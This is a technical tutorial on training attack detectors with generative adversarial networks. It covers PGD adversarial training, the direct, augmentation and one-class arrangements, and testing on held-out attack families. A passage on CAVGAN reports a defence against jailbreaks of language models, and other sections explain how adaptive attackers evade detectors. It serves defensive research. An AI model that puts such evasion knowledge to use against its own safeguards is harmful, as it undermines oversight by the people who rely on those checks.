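# Training attack detectors with generative adversarial networks

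## Detectors, unseen attacks and the two-network game

An attack detector is a classifier that labels an input as attack or benign. The input may be a file, a network connection, a trace of processor activity or a message to a chatbot. Developers usually fit a detector to recorded examples of both classes. After deployment it encounters attacks that differ from the recorded ones, because attackers alter their tools and invent new ones. One response is to train the detector against a second neural network, the generator, which keeps producing attacks that the current detector misses. The idea comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which machine-learning researchers introduced in 2014 to produce realistic images. The main question is how much such training helps against attacks that nobody had recorded.

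*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a malware detector handles new files. It collected 3.2 million benign and malicious files that first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. A standard classifier trained on the first 52 weeks of files and tested on the last 12 flagged 94.48% of the malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones. It did worse on two groups: 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training set, and 6,315 files that every antivirus product had at first missed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the detector catches more of the attacks, was 0.9971 on the whole test set, 0.8992 on the new families and 0.5722 on the missed files. Part of the drop from 0.9971 is an artefact, because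 this measure falls as attacks become rarer, and malicious files made up half of the whole test set but only about 1 or 2% of the files used to score each of the two groups. Rarity cannot explain why the missed files scored lower than the new families, because there were more missed files and both groups were scored against the same benign files.

The mismatch tends to return after each repair. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) attributes this to the incentives of malware authors, who profit from disguising old features and finding new methods. A new malware family may even match benign software on every feature the detector receives, in which case no training on those features will separate the two.

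### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose four attacks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five benign inputs score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four attacks and one of the five benign inputs, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0%, but it also lowers the detection rate to 50%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the defence, which is 25% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one.

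AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign input. It does not depend on the threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 attack-benign pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless. If every attack scored above 95% of benign traffic and below the remaining 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95, but the detector would catch nothing at a threshold that held false positives to 1%. Zaro (2026) found something close to this in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which tested network detectors on port scans (an attacker's probes for open services on a machine) after removing all port scans from the training data. One detector had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of the scans at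 a 1% false positive rate. Even that rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million benign daily connections, so operators need strict thresholds.

### New samples, new variants and new families

An "unseen" attack may differ from the training data slightly or completely. Suppose a detector's training set includes password guessing against SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine, but no web attacks. A new sample is another instance of a known attack, such as the same guessing tool run on another day against another server. A new variant is an altered form of a known attack. For example, the attacker might slow the tool down and pad its packets, which changes the connection statistics while the guessing continues. A new family is a kind of attack absent from training, such as sending database commands through a web form. *FARM* (2026), a study of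 malware classification, draws a similar distinction between changed behaviour in known families, which it calls covariate drift, and the arrival of new families, which it calls label drift.

An adaptive attacker optimises an attack against the finished detector. In the same example, the attacker sends trial connections, notes which ones the detector blocks, and adjusts the timing until one passes. The term describes how the attacker chooses the attack, which may be a new variant or a new family.

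Published claims about unseen or "zero-day" attacks (those that defenders have had no chance to study) often concern only new samples or new variants. Zaro lists several works that build supposed zero-day attacks from known ones, one of them with a GAN, without checking whether the results behave like a new family. Other work uses the label more carefully. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains a detector of maliciously altered images on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each in turn, but does not present this as a test of unseen attacks because the detector had trained on examples of all of them.

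Zaro had planned to use perturbed attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and added held-out family tests only as a sanity check, which the stand-in failed. In a held-out family test, the experimenter removes every sample of one attack family from training, retrains the detector and measures how much of that family it catches. Zaro did this for six families of network attack in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public set of labelled traffic. To perturb known attacks, he changed only features that an attacker controls, and at most roughly doubled the value of a typical feature. The detection rates below are for thresholds set at a 1% false positive rate.

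| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, strongest perturbation tried | Held-out families, mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The figures for known attacks are upper bounds, because Zaro split the traffic at random and near-identical connections from one attack session landed in both training and test data. The drop in the last column is harder to dismiss, and it recurred on a second dataset for the three detectors he ran there. XGBoost caught 4% of password-guessing attacks when that family was left out of training. All four detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service attack when that family was left out, probably because ordinary denial-of-service attacks were still in training and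 look much the same. A family labelled as new can therefore have features close to those of a family already in training. Zaro's results show that a detector's resistance to variants is poor evidence that it will catch new families. He trained all these detectors in the ordinary way, so the results don't show what training against a generator would add.

Detectors need separate testing against adaptive attackers, who tailor their attacks to a particular defence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and how others circumvented thirteen defences with attacks designed for each. These attackers may be white-box, with full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters, or black-box, able only to submit inputs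 and read the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use much simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasive ones, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring images.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training is training a model on inputs chosen to make its current version fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

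$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$x$ is an input with its correct label $y$, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The max, called the inner maximisation, searches for the permitted change that gives the current model the highest loss. The min adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses.

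Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss here. For images, where $S$ usually lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the model's answer worse.
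3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Bring any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge (the projection), and return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel of value 100 may then lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108, where it stays. The model then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image with the correct label. The next time the image is used, PGD starts from a new random point and attacks the updated model.

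The strength of the inner search matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. When $\varepsilon$ was large, the networks adapted to the narrow set of examples that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. PGD looked more dependable because it reached very similar losses from 100,000 random starting points around a single image. This is good evidence that gradient methods could not easily find a point with much higher loss, though it doesn't prove that no such point exists.

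If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no permitted attack would succeed, but this guarantee would not cover changes outside $S$. In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the perturbations exceeded the size used in training. For files and network packets, even defining $S$ is hard. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that an attacker can recolour any pixel and still have a valid picture, whereas replacing a program's call to write a file with a call to read one changes what the program does. There is also no obvious way to judge one such replacement smaller than another, so PGD's method of many small steps has no direct counterpart for files and packets.

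### The generative adversarial game

A GAN hands the search to a second network. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the other network, the discriminator, to police. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

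$$\min_G\,\max_D\; V,\qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives real samples a high probability, and the second is large when $D$ gives generated samples a low probability. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise $V$ and updating the generator to lower it. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cai, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of privacy and security uses, describes the generator as the attacker and the discriminator as the defender in work on attacks, and reports that work on privacy often reverses these roles.

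Given a fixed generator, one can work out what the best discriminator would be. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution of the real data and $p_g$ that of the generator's samples. Written as an integral over samples, the objective is

$$V = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

Assume that $D$ can take any value at each $x$ independently of its value elsewhere, the idealisation behind an exercise in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs. Then it is enough to maximise the bracket at each point. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $u$ for $D(x)$. The derivative of $a\log u + b\log(1-u)$ is $a/u - b/(1-u)$, which is zero at $u = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative, so this point is the maximum, and the optimal discriminator is

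$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of sample, A and B, and the real data are 80% A and 20% B. As the generator's mix approaches that of the data, the best possible discriminator changes like this:

| Generator's output | D* for A | D* for B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% A, 80% B | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 0.57 | 0.33 | −1.34 |
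| 80% A, 20% B | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

In the last row the generator matches the data, and $D^*$ is 1/2 for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum for the generator, with $V = -\log 4 \approx -1.39$. At this equilibrium, neither network can improve by changing alone, and the discriminator cannot tell real data from generated data. If the real data are recorded attacks, a generator that reaches the optimum of the original game reproduces their distribution, so it supplies new samples of the recorded attack families but no new families.

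### Searching afresh or learning to search

PGD starts a new search for each input, and the search's only lasting result is its effect on the model being trained. A GAN instead trains a generator network to do the searching. The generator stores what it learns from each batch in its weights and can then produce another candidate in a single forward pass. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, stays near a recorded input but follows the gradient anywhere within that neighbourhood. A generator can move further from recorded inputs if its designers allow it, but its inputs, architecture and constraints still limit what it can produce, and it may narrow to a few kinds of output (mode collapse). Its feedback comes from a discriminator that has seen only recorded and generated samples.

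Training a detector with a generative adversarial network involves a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the rest. The discriminator can learn to tell real samples from generated ones, or attacks from benign inputs, but only some versions of the task produce a usable detector. The generator's search space must be wide enough to contain attacks worth learning from and narrow enough to exclude broken ones. Developers must also decide how to alternate updates between the two networks, when to stop, how much computing power to use, and how to spot failed training in time to correct it. They then need to test the finished detector on attack families that were not used in training. The same choices arise under different constraints for processor attacks, machine-written text, and the guard models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. How much the method helps against unseen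 attacks depends on how developers make these choices.

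## Deciding what the discriminator must tell apart

A discriminator trained in the original game recognises generated samples, not attacks, so building an attack detector requires either changing the discriminator's task or training another model. There are three main arrangements. In the direct arrangement, the discriminator learns to separate attacks from benign inputs and then becomes the detector. In the augmentation arrangement, the discriminator keeps its original task, and developers train a separate detector on the generator's output. In the one-class arrangement, developers have only normal data, so the generator supplies outliers that stand in for attacks.

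### The direct arrangement

The generator takes a recorded attack $x$ and returns an altered version $G(x)$. $D(x)$ now means the estimated probability that $x$ is an attack. Each network tries to reduce its own loss:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}[\log(1-D(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[\log D(x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[\log D(G(x))]$$

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[\log(1-D(G(x)))] + \text{penalty for invalid attacks}$$

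Without its last term, $L_D$ would be the ordinary loss for a two-class detector. The last term rewards the discriminator for flagging altered attacks, and $\lambda$ sets their weight in the loss. One round of training for a password-guessing detector might run as follows.

1. Draw a batch of benign connections and a batch of recorded guessing sessions.
2. Let the generator alter each session, for example by changing the delay between guesses.
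3. Update the discriminator on all three groups, labelling the recorded and the altered sessions as attacks.
4. Update the generator so that the discriminator gives its sessions a lower attack probability, and penalise sessions that no longer guess passwords.

After training, the developers discard the generator and deploy the discriminator with a threshold.

The generator could instead minimise $\log D(G(x))$, which also falls as the discriminator is fooled, but it would then learn slowly when the discriminator is rarely fooled. Suppose the discriminator gives an altered attack a probability of 0.99. The gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into a probability) is $D$, or 0.99, for $-\log(1-D)$, but only $1-D$, or 0.01, for $\log D$.

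The pointwise argument used for the original game also gives the best discriminator here. If $p_b$, $p_a$ and $p_G$ are the densities of benign inputs, recorded attacks and altered attacks, then

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_a(x)+\lambda p_G(x)}{p_b(x)+p_a(x)+\lambda p_G(x)}$$

Where altered attacks don't overlap with benign inputs, $D^*$ is 1, however good the generator becomes. Where they do overlap, $D^*$ depends on $\lambda$. For example, if a kind of connection makes up 10% of benign traffic and 10% of altered attacks but never occurs among recorded attacks, its best score is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.025/0.125 = 0.2 with $\lambda = 0.25$. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags both these attacks and the matching benign traffic when $\lambda = 1$, and lets both through when $\lambda = 0.25$. The penalty for invalid attacks also protects against false alarms, because if the generator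 turns an attack into something harmless and the label stays "attack", the discriminator learns to flag harmless behaviour.

A direct arrangement does not need a generator network. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *GAT*, short for generative adversarial training, produce their attacks with PGD. For an image classifier with $K$ classes, they train $K$ binary detectors. Detector $k$ separates clean images of class $k$ from images of other classes that PGD has altered:

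$$\max_{D_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in k}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\log(1-D_k(x+\delta))\Big]$$

Here $D_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a clean image of class $k$, and the inner search looks for the change that makes an image from another class look most like a clean image of class $k$ to the detector. The classifier predicts a class for each incoming image, and the detector for that class checks the prediction. If someone alters a picture of a 3 until the classifier labels it an 8, the detector for 8s checks it, having been trained on clean 8s and on altered pictures of every other digit. The word "generative" refers to Yin and colleagues' other use of each detector as an unnormalised density model, a function that is higher where images of its class are more common but does not add up to 1.

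Yin and colleagues claim that the method withstands white-box attacks of bounded size. This claim covers new variants inside the permitted set $S$, but not new attack families. They also refer readers to Tramèr and colleagues (2020) for a thorough evaluation, so their own results should not be the only basis for trusting the method.

### The augmentation arrangement

Here the discriminator plays the original game on recorded attacks, and $D(x)$ is again the probability that $x$ is real. The generator starts from noise $z$. A separate detector $F$, whose output is the probability of an attack, then trains on benign inputs, recorded attacks and generated attacks, with a weight $\mu$ on the generated ones:

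$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

$$L_F = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}[\log(1-F(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[\log F(x)] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log F(G(z))]$$

Developers deploy $F$ and discard the other two networks. They can't deploy the discriminator because it has never received a benign input, so its output for ordinary web browsing would be arbitrary. EVAX, which detects attacks on processors, uses this arrangement.

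One advantage is a wider choice of detectors. In the direct arrangement, the detector in practice has to be a neural network, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through it. Here no gradient passes through $F$, so it can be a random forest or a set of boosted trees, the two kinds of detector that did best on held-out families in Zaro's tests. The disadvantage is that the generator gets no feedback about which attacks $F$ misses. It learns to produce samples that resemble recorded attacks, and $F$ may already catch most of those. Extra samples are most likely to help when an attack family has very few recorded examples.

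Evidence from image recognition is mixed. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, compared methods for detecting images that belong to none of a classifier's known classes. Two of them, GOpenMax and OSRCI, add GAN-made images to the training data of a separate model. A much simpler baseline treats an image as likely to be unknown if the classifier's highest class probability is low. On CIFAR10, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.675 for GOpenMax and 0.699 for OSRCI. On three other image sets, the GAN-based methods were ahead by at most 0.024. Kong and Ramanan took the figures for both GAN-based methods from earlier papers, which means small differences may reflect the set-up.

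### Why a perfect generator ruins a one-class detector

A company that has logs of normal traffic but no recorded attacks can't rely on a GAN trained on those logs to give it a discriminator that detects attacks by assigning them a low probability of being "real". At the equilibrium of the original GAN game, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every normal input. Many attacks will be inputs that neither the data nor the generator produces, and for these the formula for the best discriminator becomes 0/0. The training objective therefore does not determine the output, which depends instead on how the network generalizes beyond its training samples.

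An imperfect generator can be more useful, because if it produces samples near the normal data but not among them, the discriminator has to draw a boundary between the two. *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) made this idea precise for the related problem of training a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Its discriminator sorts inputs into $K$ real classes and one extra class for generated samples.

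They first proved that a perfect generator need not improve the classifier. A classifier can fit the labelled examples but do badly on new ones. Its relative probabilities for the real classes depend only on the ratios between their exponentiated scores, so a sufficiently flexible network could rescale these scores at every input until they add up to 1 without changing those probabilities. The extra class has a fixed exponentiated score of 1, so its probability becomes 1/(1+1) = 1/2, which is the best possible answer when generated and real samples have the same distribution. The bad classifier can therefore do as well on the full training objective as a good one.

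Dai and colleagues' alternative is a complement generator, which fills the low-density space around and between the classes. Let $f$ be the features that the network computes from an input. For each class $k$, let $F_k$ be the region where the density of that class exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_k$, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be a convex region that contains all of these. The generator should cover what is left:

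$$F_G = \mathcal{B} \setminus \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

Dai and colleagues proved that the trained network classifies every point in the dense regions correctly if the regions don't touch, each contains a labelled example, and the network handles its training data correctly. The proof is by contradiction. If a point belonging to class 1 were misclassified, it would get its highest score, say 1, for another class, say class 2. Suppose a labelled example of class 2 has a score of 3 for that class. Scores are linear in the features, so every point on the straight line joining the two would have a class 2 score between 1 and 3. But the line crosses the gap between the regions, where training on generated samples has pushed every real-class score to zero or below, so the misclassification can't happen.

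In practice, they trained the generator with

$$\min_G\; -\mathcal{H}(p_G) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\big[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\epsilon]\big] + \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}f(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The entropy term $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety among the generated samples. The middle term penalises samples in regions where a separate density model estimates that real data are dense. The last term, called feature matching, keeps the average features of generated samples close to those of real ones.

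The experiments support variety more clearly than low density. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, feature matching alone gave an error rate of 6.83%. Adding a term for varied features reduced it to 4.63%, and adding another to make the classifier more decisive reduced it to 4.25%. The low-density penalty then reduced it only to 4.19%. Dai and colleagues explain that the generated house numbers already had very low density, so the penalty had little effect. On handwritten digits, where the generator made realistic images, the penalty reduced the average number of errors from 85.0 to 79.5, but the standard deviations, 11.7 and 9.8, were larger than that reduction.

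A later analysis, *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020), objects that filling the whole complement is too strong a requirement, since real data occupy only a small part of the feature space and the complement is nearly all of it. It argues for a weaker condition, that some generated sample lies between two real ones, at least one of them labelled. This fits the proof above, which needs only one generated point on the line.

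For attack detection, the argument favours a complement generator, which surrounds the normal data instead of copying them. A detector trained this way may flag rare but legitimate activity, such as a backup that runs once a year, because it also sits in a low-density region. The detector may also miss an attack whose features match those of common normal traffic, because the generator avoids dense regions.

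### Choosing the checkpoint with real outliers

Since the discriminator is useful before equilibrium and may be useless at it, developers have to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, to deploy. Kong and Ramanan's OpenGAN addresses this. With $D(x)$ as the probability that $x$ is normal, its objective is

$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}[\log(1-D(x))] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

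Setting $\lambda_G = 0$ leaves an ordinary classifier trained on real outliers. Setting $\lambda_o = 0$ gives a plain GAN, which earlier researchers had found unreliable, partly because its training is unstable. Kong and Ramanan made the plain GAN work by testing every checkpoint on a small validation set of real outliers and keeping the best. Two easier rules, taking the last checkpoint and taking the one with the lowest training error, both failed. Across 50 passes through the training data, how well a discriminator detected generated samples did not predict how well it detected real outliers. Developers therefore can't select a one-class detector using generated samples alone.

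The validation outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. In the most informative experiment, the normal data were TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the validation outliers came from each of four other image sets in turn. The table gives the mean AUROC, calculated from the published results, over the 12 combinations in which the test outliers came from a different set than the validation outliers. The discriminator received either raw pixels or the features of a classifier trained on the 200 classes.

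| Use of outliers | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Train on real outliers only | 0.512 | 0.893 |
| Train on generated outliers, select on real ones | 0.944 | 0.980 |
| Train on both | 0.959 | 0.980 |

This resembles a test on held-out attack families, and the generator helps a great deal. A classifier trained only on the pixels of one outlier set did no better than chance on the others. Using features instead of pixels closed most of the gap even without a generator. With features, adding real outliers to the generated ones during training did not improve performance.

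But these outliers were easy to detect because handwritten digits look nothing like TinyImageNet photographs, whereas attackers try to resemble normal users. A harder experiment used street scenes, in which the outliers were pixels of unlisted objects such as pushchairs. When trained only on generated outliers, the feature-based discriminator had an AUROC of 0.709, below the highest-probability baseline's 0.721. Training on real outliers alone gave 0.861, and adding the generator raised this to 0.885. The plain GAN beat the classifier trained on real outliers when those outliers came from only 10 images, but the classifier did better with 50. If the same holds for attacks, a developer who can collect a modest number of relevant ones should train on them and expect a smaller improvement from adding the generator.

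### Outliers altered by an attacker

OpenGAN's results don't cover an attacker who adjusts an input to fool the finished discriminator. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested this with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. With CIFAR10 as the normal data, the feature-based OpenGAN had an AUROC of 0.971 on unaltered images. When PGD altered both the normal images and the outliers, this fell to 0.266, far below chance. The paper also notes that OpenGAN's evaluation ran the network in training mode, where the other images in a batch can influence an image's score, so its results on unaltered images may be somewhat too high.

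Their own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), combines the one-class arrangement with PGD. A fixed network $f_\theta$, itself the product of adversarial training, turns images into features. The generator produces features directly, and $D$ is again the probability that an input is normal:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\Big[\log\min_{x^*} D(f_\theta(x^*))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{x^*} D(f_\theta(x^*))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

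PGD approximates the inner searches over altered images $x^*$. It makes normal images look like outliers and outliers look normal. It does not alter the generated features, because the generator has already shaped them to fool the discriminator and they change throughout training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained with food photographs as the real outliers, selected the checkpoint using images of house numbers, and tested on eight other image sets.

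With CIFAR10 as the normal data, ATD's AUROC was 0.943 on unaltered images, 0.837 when PGD altered only the normal images, 0.862 when it altered only the outliers, and 0.693 when it altered both. The best earlier method tested reached 0.415 when PGD altered both. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ATD reached only 0.553 with both groups altered, which is barely above chance.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Azizmalayeri and colleagues changed them on CIFAR10:

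| Feature network | Discriminator trained on PGD-altered images | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, both groups altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.706 | 0.029 |
| Adversarially trained | No | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| None (works on pixels) | Yes | 0.923 | 0.560 |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 0.943 | 0.693 |

The choice of feature network made the largest difference, and training the discriminator on altered images added 0.18 to the AUROC. Every version in the comparison has a generator, so the results don't show how much the generated outliers contribute. The evidence for leaving generated samples unaltered is also weak, because altering them with PGD in the pixel version only lowered the AUROC from 0.560 to 0.546.

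### What newer designs change

GAT, OpenGAN and ATD date from 2019 to 2022 and work on images. Two newer designs change the discriminator's inputs or its labels. *CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the direct arrangement to a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes from a prompt while producing an answer. Its discriminator separates the activations of benign requests from those of harmful ones, including those a generator has altered. When it flags a request, the system adds a safety warning to the prompt and has the model answer again.

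Li and colleagues tested the defence on jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They report that it stopped an average of 84.17%. That is the mean for two of the three models in their results:

| Model | Jailbreaks stopped, no added defence | Jailbreaks stopped, with discriminator | Benign requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.12% | 91.12% | 98.00% → 91.40% |
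| Llama3.1-8B | 11.34% | 77.22% | 99.60% → 93.60% |
| Mistral-8B | 18.59% | 76.37% | 99.60% → 91.06% |

Including Mistral-8B brings the average down to 81.57%. The improvement over the undefended models is large, and the defence stopped more jailbreaks than SmoothLLM or RA-LLM, the two other defences in the comparison. It also reduced the share of benign requests that the models answered by 6 to 9 percentage points. The averages are success rates for the whole system, not detection rates for the discriminator, because stopping a flagged jailbreak still depends on how the model responds to the warning. Li and colleagues' comparison with different defences does not isolate the effect of training against a generator.

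In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) give the discriminator finer labels, training it to separate clean images from five types of manipulation, including PGD, visible patches and geometric distortion, and to tell those types apart. They leave the final decision to a separate classifier, on the grounds that different attacks can look alike to the discriminator. This classifier uses five measures of how stable a network's prediction and internal features remain when the image is flipped, blurred or otherwise changed. The whole system had an AUROC of 0.921 on TinyImageNet, but this was for manipulation types that the discriminator had trained on, and Boughdiri and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive zero-day attacks remain a risk. Naming the attack type may help an operator respond, but a fixed list has no category for a new family of attacks.

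Neither design removes the basic choice, which depends mostly on what data the developers have.

| Arrangement | Use it when | Deployed part | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | There are recorded attacks and benign inputs, attacks can be altered without breaking them, and new variants are the main worry | The discriminator | Altered attacks that overlap with benign inputs cause false alarms |
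| Augmentation | Some attack families have few examples, or the detector must be a model that can't pass gradients to a generator | A separately trained detector | The generator adds samples that the detector already catches |
| One-class | Normal data are plentiful, and the few known attacks or other outliers are enough for choosing a checkpoint but not for training | The discriminator from the checkpoint that does best on those outliers | Rare benign inputs look like attacks, and attacks that resemble normal data pass |

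## Setting the generator's search space

Apart from the recorded attacks, the detector learns only from samples the generator can produce, which make up the search space. The limits of this space depend on the generator's input and capacity, which features the generator may change, how and by how much it may change them, and the check that an output is still an attack.

### Inputs, limits and capacity

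A generator that receives only random noise must produce either a whole attack, as in the original GAN, or a change that developers add to a recorded attack. A generator that receives a recorded attack, called a seed, only has to alter it. Adding a class label to the input lets developers request a particular attack family, but only one that is in the training data.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) reviews generators that attack image classifiers. Some receive the image, and others also receive the gradient of the classifier's loss. The generator in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) receives noise as well. Baytaş and Deb give their generator only noise, because they expect a generator that receives a single image or gradient to settle on one subtle perturbation around it. They report robustness comparable to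 that of earlier methods. For files and network traffic, altering a working attack is more likely to produce another working attack than building one from noise.

Developers can build limits into the network itself:

$$x' = x + m\odot\varepsilon\odot\tanh(g(x,z))$$

Here $g(x,z)$ is the network's raw output for the seed $x$ and noise $z$, and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The vector $\varepsilon$ sets the largest change for each feature, $m$ is 1 for features that the generator may alter and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 seconds for the delay between password guesses, the generator can't change the delay by more than 3 seconds, whatever its weights. For a feature that attackers can only increase, such as packet size, a function with a range from 0 to 1 can replace $\tanh$. A penalty on large changes is a looser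 limit, since the generator can still make a large change if it fools the discriminator well enough to outweigh the penalty.

The kind of change a generator makes matters as much as its size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes generators that create disturbances to fool a network from generative models of the variation already in the data. A model of natural variation could produce examples of how guessing sessions differ between fast and slow networks, but not of how an attacker would disguise a session.

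The generator's capacity determines how much of the allowed space it reaches. Without noise, it returns one altered version of each seed, while PGD with random starts can return many. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) compared a generator that finds a single perturbation with two versions of a method that learns a distribution of perturbations. On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, the classifier trained against single perturbations got 48.55% of images right under 20 steps of PGD, and the other two got 51.95% and 52.28%. The comparison used a rebuilt version of the single-perturbation method, and the researchers could not reproduce that method's published results.

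Noise in the input doesn't guarantee variety in the output. *NAG* (2017), a method for generating perturbations, adds a term that pushes them apart:

$$L_d = -\sum_{n} d\big(f^i(x_n+\delta_n),\, f^i(x_n+\delta'_n)\big)$$

Here $f^i$ gives the target classifier's features at layer $i$, $d$ is a distance, and $\delta_n$ and $\delta'_n$ are two different perturbations. Without this term, the generator may learn only a few effective perturbations, a form of mode collapse that shrinks the search space in practice.

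Jang and colleagues also reward diversity, and their generator builds up each perturbation over several rounds. Their published code, *l2l da*, sets the weight on diversity to 0.02 for handwritten digits, 0.3 for TinyImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR10, so developers will probably need to tune it for each dataset. Jang and colleagues report better robustness to various white-box and black-box attacks, but according to the code's instructions, they chose when to stop training by looking at test performance, which tends to make the results too favourable. Two attack algorithms with the same limit on how much each pixel can change search the same set of images, so robustness to both is weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks outside that set.

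### Altered features and altered attacks

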